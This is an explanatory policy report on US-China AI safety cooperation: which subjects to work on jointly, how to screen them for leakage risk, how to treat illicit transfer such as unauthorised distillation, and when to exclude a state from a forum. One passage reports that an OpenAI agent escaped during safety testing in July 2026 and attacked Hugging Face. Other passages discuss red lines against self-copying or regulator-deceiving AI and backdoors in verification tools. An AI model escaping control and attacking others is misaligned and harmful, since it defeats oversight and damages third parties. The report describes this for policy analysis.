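# AI safety cooperation with China: choosing subjects, deciding who takes part, and answering illicit technology transfer

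## The problem and the basic terms

AI safety cooperation with China is work that Chinese and foreign governments, scientists or companies do together to prevent accidents and misuse involving advanced AI systems. It ran into a dispute over copying on 8 September 2026, when the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American AI models on a mass scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a line for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI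 communication channel* (2026). Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. A neutral name is "bilateral AI dialogue".

A government that wants to cooperate with China on AI safety has three decisions to make. It has to choose what to work on, because working on some subjects reveals more useful knowledge than working on others. It has to decide whom to admit to a given meeting and when it may fairly leave a state out. And it has to decide how to respond to illicit technology transfer, knowing that a penalty may end the talks. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group warned in July 2026, in a Reuters report on CTV News, that Chinese retaliation for US penalties could "scuttle" both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit.

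Governments can link AI safety cooperation to illicit technology transfer or keep the two issues separate. Linkage makes progress on one issue depend on conduct in another, as when a government refuses safety talks until the illicit transfers stop. Separation means that different officials handle each issue, with its own schedule and conditions, so that a dispute over one does not stop work on the other.

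### What cooperation can consist of

The main forms of cooperation differ in how much each side must reveal. The more a side reveals, the greater the risk of leakage, which occurs when sensitive information or useful capability passes to another party through the cooperation.

Exchanging views is the form of cooperation that reveals the least. Officials or scientists tell each other which dangers worry them, and they can do this using published material. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for example, names deliberate misuse and loss of control as risks of the most advanced AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) records that the United States, China and 27 other nations signed it. Signing did not require any of them to give outsiders access to a laboratory.

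Warning of incidents is harder, since a government must quickly admit that something has gone wrong. An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack. To give a useful warning, a government has to say which systems are at risk and how the trouble spreads, and those details can expose a weakness in its own companies. The September agreement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

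Agreeing on testing practice means deciding how to find out, before a model's release, whether it can do something dangerous. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for this, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, according to the Reuters report on CTV News, while American companies may voluntarily submit theirs to a federal testing centre. Sharing rules on how often to repeat a trial or how to report uncertainty would reveal very little. Sharing a good test of whether a model can write malicious software would reveal expert knowledge about such software, and sharing the scores would show how advanced a country's models are.

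Joint research goes further still. Scientists from both countries work on the same problem, share code, data and perhaps models, and stay in contact for months. Nobody can know beforehand what they will find, and many findings have a second use. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably is a safety result that also improves the product.

Verified limits are the most demanding form of cooperation. A limit is a promise not to build or do something, and verification lets the other side check that the promise is kept. In 2023, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed that governments define red lines for AI systems. A system that crossed one would be shut down at once, and developers would show regulators beforehand that their systems would not do so. The Center for American Progress,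 a Washington think tank, has urged the two governments to discuss moderating the speed of AI development. To check such a promise, an inspector would need some view into data centres or the models themselves.

Limits come last in this order because they have to be checked. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Without inspection, a promise like that does not require either army to reveal anything. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump also told reporters that some minimal safeguards would be good, but when they asked what he meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

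The word "safety" also needs care, because two delegations can agree to work on AI safety and have rather different work in mind. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese standard that tells companies to watch for models able to deceive humans or copy themselves, a worry many American experts share. The same body of rules also classifies content that incites "the subversion of state power" as a security risk.

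### How technology passes illicitly

Illicit technology transfer means acquiring technology by breaking a law, a contract or an access restriction. In AI there are four main routes.

- Smuggled or remotely rented chips: a buyer whom export rules bar from receiving advanced chips gets them through an intermediary who hides their destination, or rents time on such chips in another company's data centre in breach of the law or the rental terms.
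- Stolen model files: an intruder copies a model's weights, the numbers that training has set and that determine how the model behaves, and can then run the model without having paid to train it.
- Insiders taking trade secrets: an employee or contractor with lawful access to designs, code or training methods carries them to a competitor.
- Unauthorised distillation: a developer trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, against the owner's terms.

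These routes run through chip dealers, computer networks, staff and ordinary customer accounts, so all of them would stay open even if every forum excluded China. Excluding a state from a forum protects against leakage, which is a different problem, though an intelligence service might still use a meeting to look for people to recruit.

Distillation is the least familiar of the four. Suppose a company owns a large model that is good at school algebra but expensive to run. An engineer gives it 50,000 algebra problems, collects the worked solutions, and trains a small, cheap model to produce the same solutions. The small model learns more than it would from a list of correct results, because each solution shows the steps. It learns little beyond algebra, because the engineer asked about nothing else. The engineer never uses the large model's weights. This is routine engineering if one company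 owns both models, but it is unauthorised distillation if the engineer works for a competitor and the large model's owner forbids customers to train rival models on its answers.

This is why Washington and Beijing can describe the same practice so differently. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry answered the September accusations by saying distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones. That is true of the technique, but the US agencies had complained about access that breached American companies' terms of use, and defending the technique does not answer that complaint. American officials speak of theft more readily than the facts of a given case may support. In a post quoted in WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*,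 Bessent reserved his own threat for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", wording that allows that distillation could break a contract without being theft.

He named two penalties, the Entity List and sanctions. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, software or technology. Sanctions can take several forms. The most severe that the Treasury commonly uses are blocking sanctions, which freeze a target's property and bar dealings with it.

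### Kinds of forum

A forum is any standing or one-off arrangement in which states or their experts meet to discuss AI safety, from a summit to a technical working group. In official talks, which diplomats call track 1, participants speak for their governments. In unofficial talks, or track 2, scientists, former officials or company staff hold discussions that bind no one. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial, and the signatories of the 2024 statement include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Track 1.5 talks bring such people together with serving officials.

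Forums also differ in who may take part. A bilateral forum has two governments. An open-membership forum admits any state that wants to join. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session, in July 2026, brought together all 193 member states, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In a club, such as the G7, the existing members decide whom to admit. The network in which AI safety institutes compare their methods is also a club. An AI safety institute is a government body, whatever its current name, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of this network, including the United States and Kenya.

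Kenya also signed the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, so the American and Chinese circles overlap. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion piece, says China "left out" the United States from that organisation. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* says more neutrally that no major Western democracy joined. In the table below, "no" means only that a state is absent, whether it chose to stay out or the members excluded it.

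**Participation in the main forums, December 2026**

| Forum | Kind | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral AI dialogue | Bilateral, official | Yes | Yes | The Korea Times |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open | Yes | Yes, at working level | Tanner and colleagues |
| AI for Good Global Summit (International Telecommunication Union) | Open | Yes, through a state research academy | Company executives sit on its commission | Tanner and colleagues |
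| AI summits that began at Bletchley Park | By invitation | Signed the 2023 declaration | Signed the 2023 declaration | Wasil and Durgin |
| G20 innovation ministers | Club | Yes | Yes | Washington Examiner |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, digital and AI ministers | Club | Yes, 2026 host | Member | Tanner and colleagues |
| G7 | Club | No | Yes | Tanner and colleagues |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AI safety institutes) | Club | No | Yes | AI Security Institute |
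| Pax Silica (supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths) | Club | No | Yes, leads it | Tanner and colleagues |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Intergovernmental organisation, 29 founding signatories | Yes, host | No | AI Central |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Unofficial | Scientists | Scientists | Wasil and Durgin |

### What each government wants

Washington wants talks because it cannot contain every AI risk at its own border. In his November speech, Bessent gave the dialogue two aims, to guard against shared risks and to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make the first aim pressing. Chinese companies release powerful ones, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. Chinese models can also help American companies respond to AI risks. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped during safety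 testing and attacked Hugging Face, a New York company. According to a Reuters report on CTV News, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to contain the attack because the safeguards on closed American models got in the way.

The United States also wants to stay ahead in AI. Its officials regard the most advanced AI as a strategic asset, and a rival who can copy an expensive model cheaply erodes the lead that chip controls exist to protect. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would continue. But Americans who shape AI policy disagree about Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against the cheaper Chinese models, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, answered that the leading American laboratories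 want the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Allied governments should therefore ask which parts of the American case are about security and which are about market share.

Beijing has its own reasons to fear AI accidents. Xi said at the White House that China and the United States have a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Wasil and Durgin found Chinese scientists writing about runaway AI in 2024 and earlier, well before the present talks. A dialogue with Washington also confirms China's standing. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the September accusations but described both countries as major AI powers that should strengthen cooperation.

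Beijing also wants an end to technology controls. It presents them as an attempt at monopoly, and in Shanghai in July Xi objected both to stretching the idea of national security too far and to any one country's dominance of AI. The economic motive is plain. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. There is also a safety argument for ending the controls. Industry observers told Reuters that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and spend what they have on making models more capable. If so, chip controls may make Chinese models less safe. But a laboratory that puts capability first when chips are scarce may well do the same when they are plentiful, which weakens the argument.

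The two governments both want to avoid a disaster but disagree about who should hold the technology. They have kept talking without settling that disagreement. The United States tightened its technology restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that same week. Yet according to the Chinese account of the summit, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI.

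## Choosing subjects for joint work

A government planning joint work can choose subjects in two steps. It first identifies subjects on which both countries already say they want action, because a delegation that doubts a problem exists will spend the meetings arguing about that. It then assesses what damage joint work on those subjects could do. Screening for damage takes a lot of engineers' and security officers' time, so it makes sense to screen only subjects the other side is willing to discuss.

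### Step one: what both sides already want

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents (30 Chinese, 14 American) collected in April 2024. Sixteen came from companies and most of the others from state or Communist Party bodies. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own public. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and tagged all 430 passages that described a risk from AI or a way of governing it. Two of them then separately graded how closely the countries agreed on each topic, and discussed any grades that differed. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that the two sides mostly understood the topic differently.

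They found strong overlap on only four topics: making systems transparent to users, making them reliable, using AI itself to improve safety, and consulting industry and academics. Overlap was moderate on more topics, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its answers), model evaluation, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It was weak on privacy, liability, disclosure of information about AI systems, and controls on inputs such as data and computing power.

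The United States and China agree most about ordinary product quality, and only in part about the subjects that could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a 2024 version of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the mention. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models for hazardous chemicals, but classifies this under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much AI adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. The two approaches can give different results, because a model might refuse every question on a list of banned topics and still help a patient user who breaks the project into harmless-looking parts.

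Siddiqui and colleagues recommend subjects for joint work and who should discuss each one. Governments would discuss testing models for capabilities relevant to national security and keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. Standards bodies would discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products. Industry would work on tracing AI-generated content, with Chinese companies either joining the existing Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity or meeting separately. Unofficial talks would cover newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size or using AI to test other AI.

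An important part of the study's American evidence is out of date. The executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American passages, and many of those came from Biden's order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that some American positions have outlasted changes of president, including the pursuit of influence over technical standards and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. On the Chinese side, companies supplied 115 of the 241 passages, and a company's white paper is only indirect evidence of what its government wants. The researchers also warn that common ground does not show where talks would do the most good. A planner can best use their grades as a starting list, keeping the subjects that each government has raised again recently.

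Recent statements narrow the list of subjects. Xi has asked for cooperation on AI's safety risks, and Trump said after Shenzhen that the two countries could build safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as the US broadcaster VOA reported. Washington is therefore more likely to accept a proposal to compare technical practice if it is presented as an exchange between two AI powers than as a step towards world rules. Beijing leans towards global governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wasil and Durgin quote, backs a United Nations institution to govern AI and a system of testing based on levels of risk. The testing is common ground, and a bilateral agenda can include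 it without taking up the institution.

Where governments have said little, joint statements by scientists are the next best evidence. Among those from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Beijing statement named specific red lines, including AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. Participants at a meeting in Venice singled out research on verification. An earlier statement called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. The signatories include people whom the Chinese and American governments consult, but they chose to attend a meeting about extreme risks. Their agreement therefore shows that informed people on both sides share a concern, but not how widely either government shares it.

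### Step two: what harm the work could do

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of rivals doing technical safety work together. Its summary lists three: the work may advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The full analysis divides the first risk in two, because a discovery that strengthens everyone's models raises a different concern for a government than one that helps a rival catch up.

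Sensitive information here means secrets about strategic matters other than AI. To estimate what an AI-assisted hacker could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know its weak points, and their foreign partners would learn them too. Sharing tools or machines gives partners an opportunity to do harm. One might plant a backdoor (a hidden way into software) or use shared computers for a purpose the other never agreed to.

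The paper applies this screen to four areas of work. Protocols, which are written procedures and codes of good practice, are the least risky, with minimal risk on every count. Verification mechanisms carry minimal risk of advancing capability and minimal to moderate risk on the other two counts. Evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, carry moderate risk of revealing sensitive information and minimal to moderate risk otherwise. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, is the riskiest, with moderate risk both of revealing information and of giving a partner an opening. No area is rated worse than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say governments need not avoid the two riskier areas.

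Protocols are a good subject for joint work because writing them means recording what both sides already know. The interim international report on the safety of advanced AI, to which 30 countries including the United States and China contributed in 2024, summarised existing science and did not require rivals to run experiments together. The political danger is that states and companies use standard-setting to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese influence over telecommunications standards as an example, though they call such misuse the exception.

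Verification suits joint work because the partners can decide in advance what anyone will learn. A verifier only confirms or refutes a specific claim, such as that a company trained its model on a particular set of data, whereas an evaluator asks an open question, such as what data the company used. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory to observe military activity, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the treaty had fixed. A partner might still build a backdoor into a verification tool to cheat unnoticed, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

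Evaluations are a riskier subject for joint work because testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. Adding the instruction to "think step by step" made earlier language models much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the technique into some products. A tester who shares a new technique of this kind also shares a way to improve models. A test for a dangerous capability can also help a team trying to build that capability measure its progress.

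These ratings rest on reasoning and examples. Nobody has measured how much rivals learn from each kind of work, and the paper does not weigh the risks against the benefits. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese official would probably rate some items differently. For example, an inspector counting the chips in a Chinese data centre might find some that American rules barred from going there. Each side should run the screen for itself and bring its answers to the first meeting.

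### Six candidates

The table applies both steps to six possible subjects. The findings about overlap come from Siddiqui and colleagues unless the table names another source. Risk ratings without an asterisk come from Bucknall and colleagues, who rate each area (protocols, evaluations or verification) as a whole. An asterisk marks a judgement that is in neither paper and is explained below the table.

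**Six candidate subjects, screened for shared interest and for harm**

| Subject | Do both sides want it? | Advances dangerous capability | Reveals sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Yes, both governments agreed in September 2026 (The Korea Times) | Minimal | Minimal for shared definitions, moderate for live warnings* | Minimal for shared definitions, moderate for live warnings* | Start now* |
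| Pre-release testing practice | Largely, moderate overlap and a recent American offer* | Minimal if limited to procedure* | Minimal if limited to procedure* | Minimal if limited to procedure* | Start now* |
| Biological-misuse tests | In part, moderate overlap | Minimal to moderate | High* | Moderate* | Each side tests alone, no sharing of tests* |
| Interpretability research | In part, moderate overlap | Moderate* | Minimal on public models* | Minimal on public models* | Leave to scientists, on public models* |
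| Securing model files | In part, moderate overlap on cybersecurity | Minimal | Minimal for general standards, high for actual defences* | Minimal for general standards, high for actual defences* | General standards only* |
| Verification of limits | Scientists yes, governments not yet* | Minimal | Minimal to moderate for research, high for inspections* | Minimal to moderate | Research now, limits later* |

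Incident warnings are the easiest choice, because the two presidents have already agreed on a channel. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* said on 19 November that its details were still to be settled in the coming days. Experts can work on definitions while officials negotiate the channel. Bucknall and colleagues note that countries need a shared definition of an AI incident and must decide which incidents to report and to whom. Experts on each side could start by classifying the same 20 publicly known incidents by seriousness, then compare their lists to see where they differ. A live warning is riskier than this exercise because it exposes the sender's weaknesses and could be false, sending the other side's engineers after a problem that does not exist.

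American and Chinese documents also agree that developers should test models before release, monitor them afterwards and use standard methods for both. Under a 2023 Chinese national standard, providers should test against attackers with different degrees of access, from people who see only a model's answers to people who control its inner workings. American developers run similar tests on their most powerful models. The two sides could write a common rule for checking whether a model's training data included the test questions, which would inflate its score. The risk stays minimal only if the experts leave out the scores of unreleased models and methods for getting the best performance from a model.

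Companies may move faster than governments on AI safety. China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the pledges that companies made there. Seventeen Chinese companies have also signed safety commitments released by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. A technical group could use public documents to compare the Chinese commitments with those of American companies and look for gaps.

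The two papers seem to conflict on tests for biological misuse. Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to discuss testing for dangerous capabilities, while Bucknall and colleagues warn that biological tests contain a lot of specialist knowledge. A good biological test covers the steps at which amateurs usually fail and includes the right answers, so a weapon-maker could use it as a manual. The table therefore lists the risk of revealing information as high, although Bucknall and colleagues rate that risk as moderate for evaluations in general.

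Governments can follow both recommendations if they discuss tests without sharing them. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which partners pursue a common goal independently, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Biological testing suits coordination. Each government would have its own experts write the questions and test its own country's models. The two governments would agree on which dangers to test for and, in broad terms, on what result should stop a release, but neither would see the other's questions. Researchers have built early versions of secure computing environments in which a model can be tested without its owner seeing the questions. If these prove reliable, some collaboration may become possible.

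Documents from both countries discuss interpretability research. The American ones are fairly optimistic that researchers can explain how models work, while the Chinese ones more often describe the opacity of models as a problem built into the technology. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate this research, but it deserves a moderate rating for capability, because an engineer who learns why a model makes a mistake can often correct it. Much of the risk to either side disappears if the scientists work on open-weight models and publish what they find, because neither country then learns anything the other does not.

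Scientists hardly need a government forum to do joint research. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and it stayed first in the later figures that Bucknall and colleagues report. Governments can help mainly by telling universities which kinds of joint work are allowed, so that cautious legal offices do not forbid all of it.

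Securing model files is a possible subject for joint work even between two countries that accuse each other of spying, because both have reason to fear that criminals or terrorists will steal a powerful model. Several Chinese laboratories discussed model theft in an industry report as early as 2021, and a Chinese standard calls for companies to keep the computers that train models separate from those that serve customers. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could develop general standards, including ways for an outsider to check a laboratory's security without seeing the files. They point out that countries already write common standards for encryption while keeping their own systems secret.

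Joint work on this subject can be expected to produce only modest results, for two reasons. A laboratory that learns to keep criminals out will also keep out foreign intelligence services, which may quietly oppose the work. The work also does nothing for open-weight models, so it benefits only models whose weights companies keep private, including unreleased ones.

Verification of limits needs the most careful handling, because research on it is fairly safe but actual inspections are not. Engineers don't need to enter anyone's data centre to study ways of proving how much computing power a training run used. An inspector who enters one to check whether a promise is being kept could also see its security arrangements and the weaknesses of its equipment. Some proposed devices would check how a chip is used without depending on its detailed design, which might reduce what the inspector learns.

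Neither government has asked for limits that would need such checks, and Trump's remarks about regulation suggest that Washington will not do so soon. There is still a case for starting the research now. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for checking the use of computing power as at an early stage, so a president who wanted a verified limit after a serious accident would have no trusted way to check one. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests, and their joint work on measurement in the Joint Verification Experiment helped arms control agreements to progress. The United States and China are also more likely to trust a method that their own engineers helped to design.

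### When safety work helps a rival

Some people oppose all such joint work because safety research makes models more capable as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Developers use this method to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them more useful. Safety work can also help a rival by making a system reliable enough to use. An army won't deploy a model that it can't trust to obey orders, so a method that solves this problem also gives the army a weapon it can use.

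American officials faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when they had to decide whether the Soviet Union should also have permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without authorisation from detonating a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, report that the United States shared the basic designs. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

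These locks, too, could make an arsenal easier to use, because a general who trusts the lock on a warhead may be readier to move it close to the front. But an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and a Soviet lock made that less likely. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that copies itself across the internet, since it would spread beyond the country that built it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share a technique for preventing this if the technique lowered the risk for everyone and revealed no commercial or military secrets.

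But the precedent does not justify every kind of joint research. The United States handed over a design it already understood, so it could judge beforehand what the Soviet Union would learn, which partners in open-ended research cannot do. An engineer can also describe a lock without describing the bomb, because the lock is a separate part, whereas a training method changes the whole model and may improve everything it does. The comparison therefore supports sharing finished safety tools more than it supports opening a joint laboratory. A tool for shutting down a runaway program is similar to the lock, but a new, unpublished method of training models to reason more reliably is not, even if a safety team invented it.

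The risk of giving away technology also depends on what is already public. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is in the open literature, so an American who explained it at a meeting in Beijing would give away very little. The risk is much greater for methods that only one company knows, and a forum can leave those off its agenda. Similarly, if researchers from the two countries already publish together on a topic, a government working group on the same topic adds only a small further risk.

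A Chinese laboratory would suspect a backdoor in monitoring software from an American agency, and an American laboratory would suspect the same of Chinese software. It is better to share the design and source code, which the other side can examine and rebuild, than a finished program that it must take on trust.

### What the leaders have agreed

The presidents have so far chosen a different kind of subject. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues add that they agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control systems. That would be a much broader promise, because it would also rule out uses that leave the decision to a president, such as sorting radar signals. Siddiqui and colleagues mention only decisions about nuclear weapons, and that narrower version is safer to rely on.

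The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are less clear. The public account comes from Bessent, who described the understanding to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is narrower than the first. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first but might well comply with the second, because a human had launched the operation.

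According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement on military AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Leaving the agreement unwritten was a choice, because the leaders did put other security matters in writing. On the same day, according to Global Times, China, Russia and the United States agreed in a joint declaration to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The military AI agreement may be sincere, but a diplomat who wanted to hold Beijing to it could quote only an American minister's television interview.

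Both understandings pass the two steps easily, since the leaders wanted them and neither involves inspections. This makes them easy to agree on and leaves experts with little to do. They also show a gap in the evidence for step one. Siddiqui and colleagues sorted their documents by eight kinds of risk, which did not include the use of AI in war, so their method could not have found the subject the leaders agreed on. A planner should add the leaders' own statements to the list.

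Joint work on military AI could next specify which decisions the promise reserves for humans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to depend on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision, but may do no more than press a button. Liao also said that there were still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that people should work them out before suffering terrible consequences.

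Writing such scenarios would do fairly well in the screen if the participants invented the weapons and the crisis, but badly if they described real command systems or revealed how their own forces would respond to an attack. Retired officers and scientists in unofficial talks could do the work without speaking for either army. They could then draft a list of decisions that a machine must never take alone, with the time a human needs to make each one properly. The 2024 understanding already supplies the first item, the use of nuclear weapons.

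## Deciding when to exclude a state

Organisers who have chosen a subject can decide whether to admit a particular state by working through six questions in order.

1. Can the forum reach its goal without this state?
2. What would the state learn by attending?
3. Would it keep the rules, and could the other members see a breach?
4. Would exclusion answer conduct that matters to the forum, or unrelated conduct?
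5. What will the state do instead?
6. Can it earn its way in?

### Working through the tests

Organisers should consider the forum's goal first because some forums are pointless without the state that causes the problem. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), a review of eight case studies of international institutions, gives the example of German factories that dump chemicals in a river and harm the Dutch downstream. An agreement that left Germany out would not clean the water. Similarly, an incident channel that linked only Washington and its allies would bring no warning from Beijing of an accident in a Chinese laboratory. But American and British testers can compare results on unreleased American models without a Chinese delegation. If the forum needs the state, organisers should not exclude it entirely, and should use the remaining questions to decide which sessions and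 papers to open to it.

What a delegation would learn depends on the subject of the research. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that discoveries about how models work internally have, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who lack advanced chips. Chinese researchers may well make most of these discoveries themselves. RAND partly accepts this, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

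Whether a state would keep the rules is a separate question from whether others would notice if it broke them. Other states can easily see whether a government has published its testing procedures as promised, but they may never learn of a serious accident that it promised to report and didn't. A forum that only exchanges views has few rules to break. Where breaches are hard to see, there is often a remedy short of exclusion. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal expect states that are unsure of each other's behaviour to have a central body collect information about it. Such a body can also help members tell a deliberate breach from an excusable one.

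When deciding whether to exclude a state, a forum should consider conduct that damages the forum's own work, such as passing on confidential papers or sending false incident warnings. Unauthorised distillation is a real grievance, but it is not a reason to exclude a state from a meeting on the definition of an AI incident, which did not cause it and cannot stop it. It would be a reason for exclusion from a working group in which companies explain how they detect distillation, because a company that practises it could use what it heard to avoid detection. Even then, organisers should be precise about whom they exclude. They can turn away staff of the six companies that the American agencies accused and still admit Chinese officials and scientists.

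An excluded state may ignore the forum, work against its rules or build another. China already has alternatives. It hosts the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Neither was necessarily a reaction to exclusion, but both give Beijing somewhere to develop standards that other countries might adopt. A forum that excludes China can therefore have less influence over those countries too.

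Finally, an excluded state can work towards admission only if someone tells it the conditions. China could learn little about them from the guest list of the AI safety institutes' network. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* notes that Kenya was invited to the first meeting without having signed the declaration that launched the network, so signing was evidently not the condition. A useful condition concerns the forum's own work, and the state can meet it and others can check it. For a forum on testing, organisers might ask an applicant to publish its rules for testing models before release and to name one institution that will answer questions about them.

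Fear of embarrassment can also keep a state from applying. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* reports private speculation that Chinese officials had held off announcing an institute because it would be embarrassing if no invitation followed. Outsiders don't know whether this was the reason, but organisers can easily avoid the problem by telling a government privately whether it would qualify before it applies publicly.

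### What theory says about membership

Koremenos and colleagues offer three conjectures about membership. They assume that states deliberately design institutions to serve their own interests, that states value future gains enough to make cooperation possible, that setting up and running institutions takes resources, and that states dislike risk.

Their first conjecture is that agreements have fewer members when they are harder to enforce. The more members there are, the harder it is to stop each of them from leaving the effort to the others. If a club can keep its benefits for members, however, states have a reason to accept the burdens of joining. Punishment is also more awkward in a larger group. If one of three states breaks an agreement, the other two may have to suspend cooperation with each other to punish it.

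Membership should also be narrower when states are unsure what the others want. Demanding entry terms deter states that plan to break the rules, because such states will not think membership worth the changes required. Without such terms, members can't learn anything about a state's intentions from its decision to join. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, requires applicants to bring important domestic economic rules into line with its own.

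The conjecture is that membership widens when states dispute who gains. Two rivals dividing a benefit watch each other's share closely. With more members, each has less reason to focus on a single rival, and a state that does badly with one partner can make up for it with another.

The case studies supported the conjectures about uncertain preferences and about who gains, each strongly in two cases. The conjecture about enforcement failed in all three cases that tested it. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states rarely expel anyone from an international institution, so exclusion does little to make members follow the rules. Membership mainly gave states information about each other and some assurance about each other's intentions. Three cases are few, but they don't support excluding a state as a way to enforce rules.

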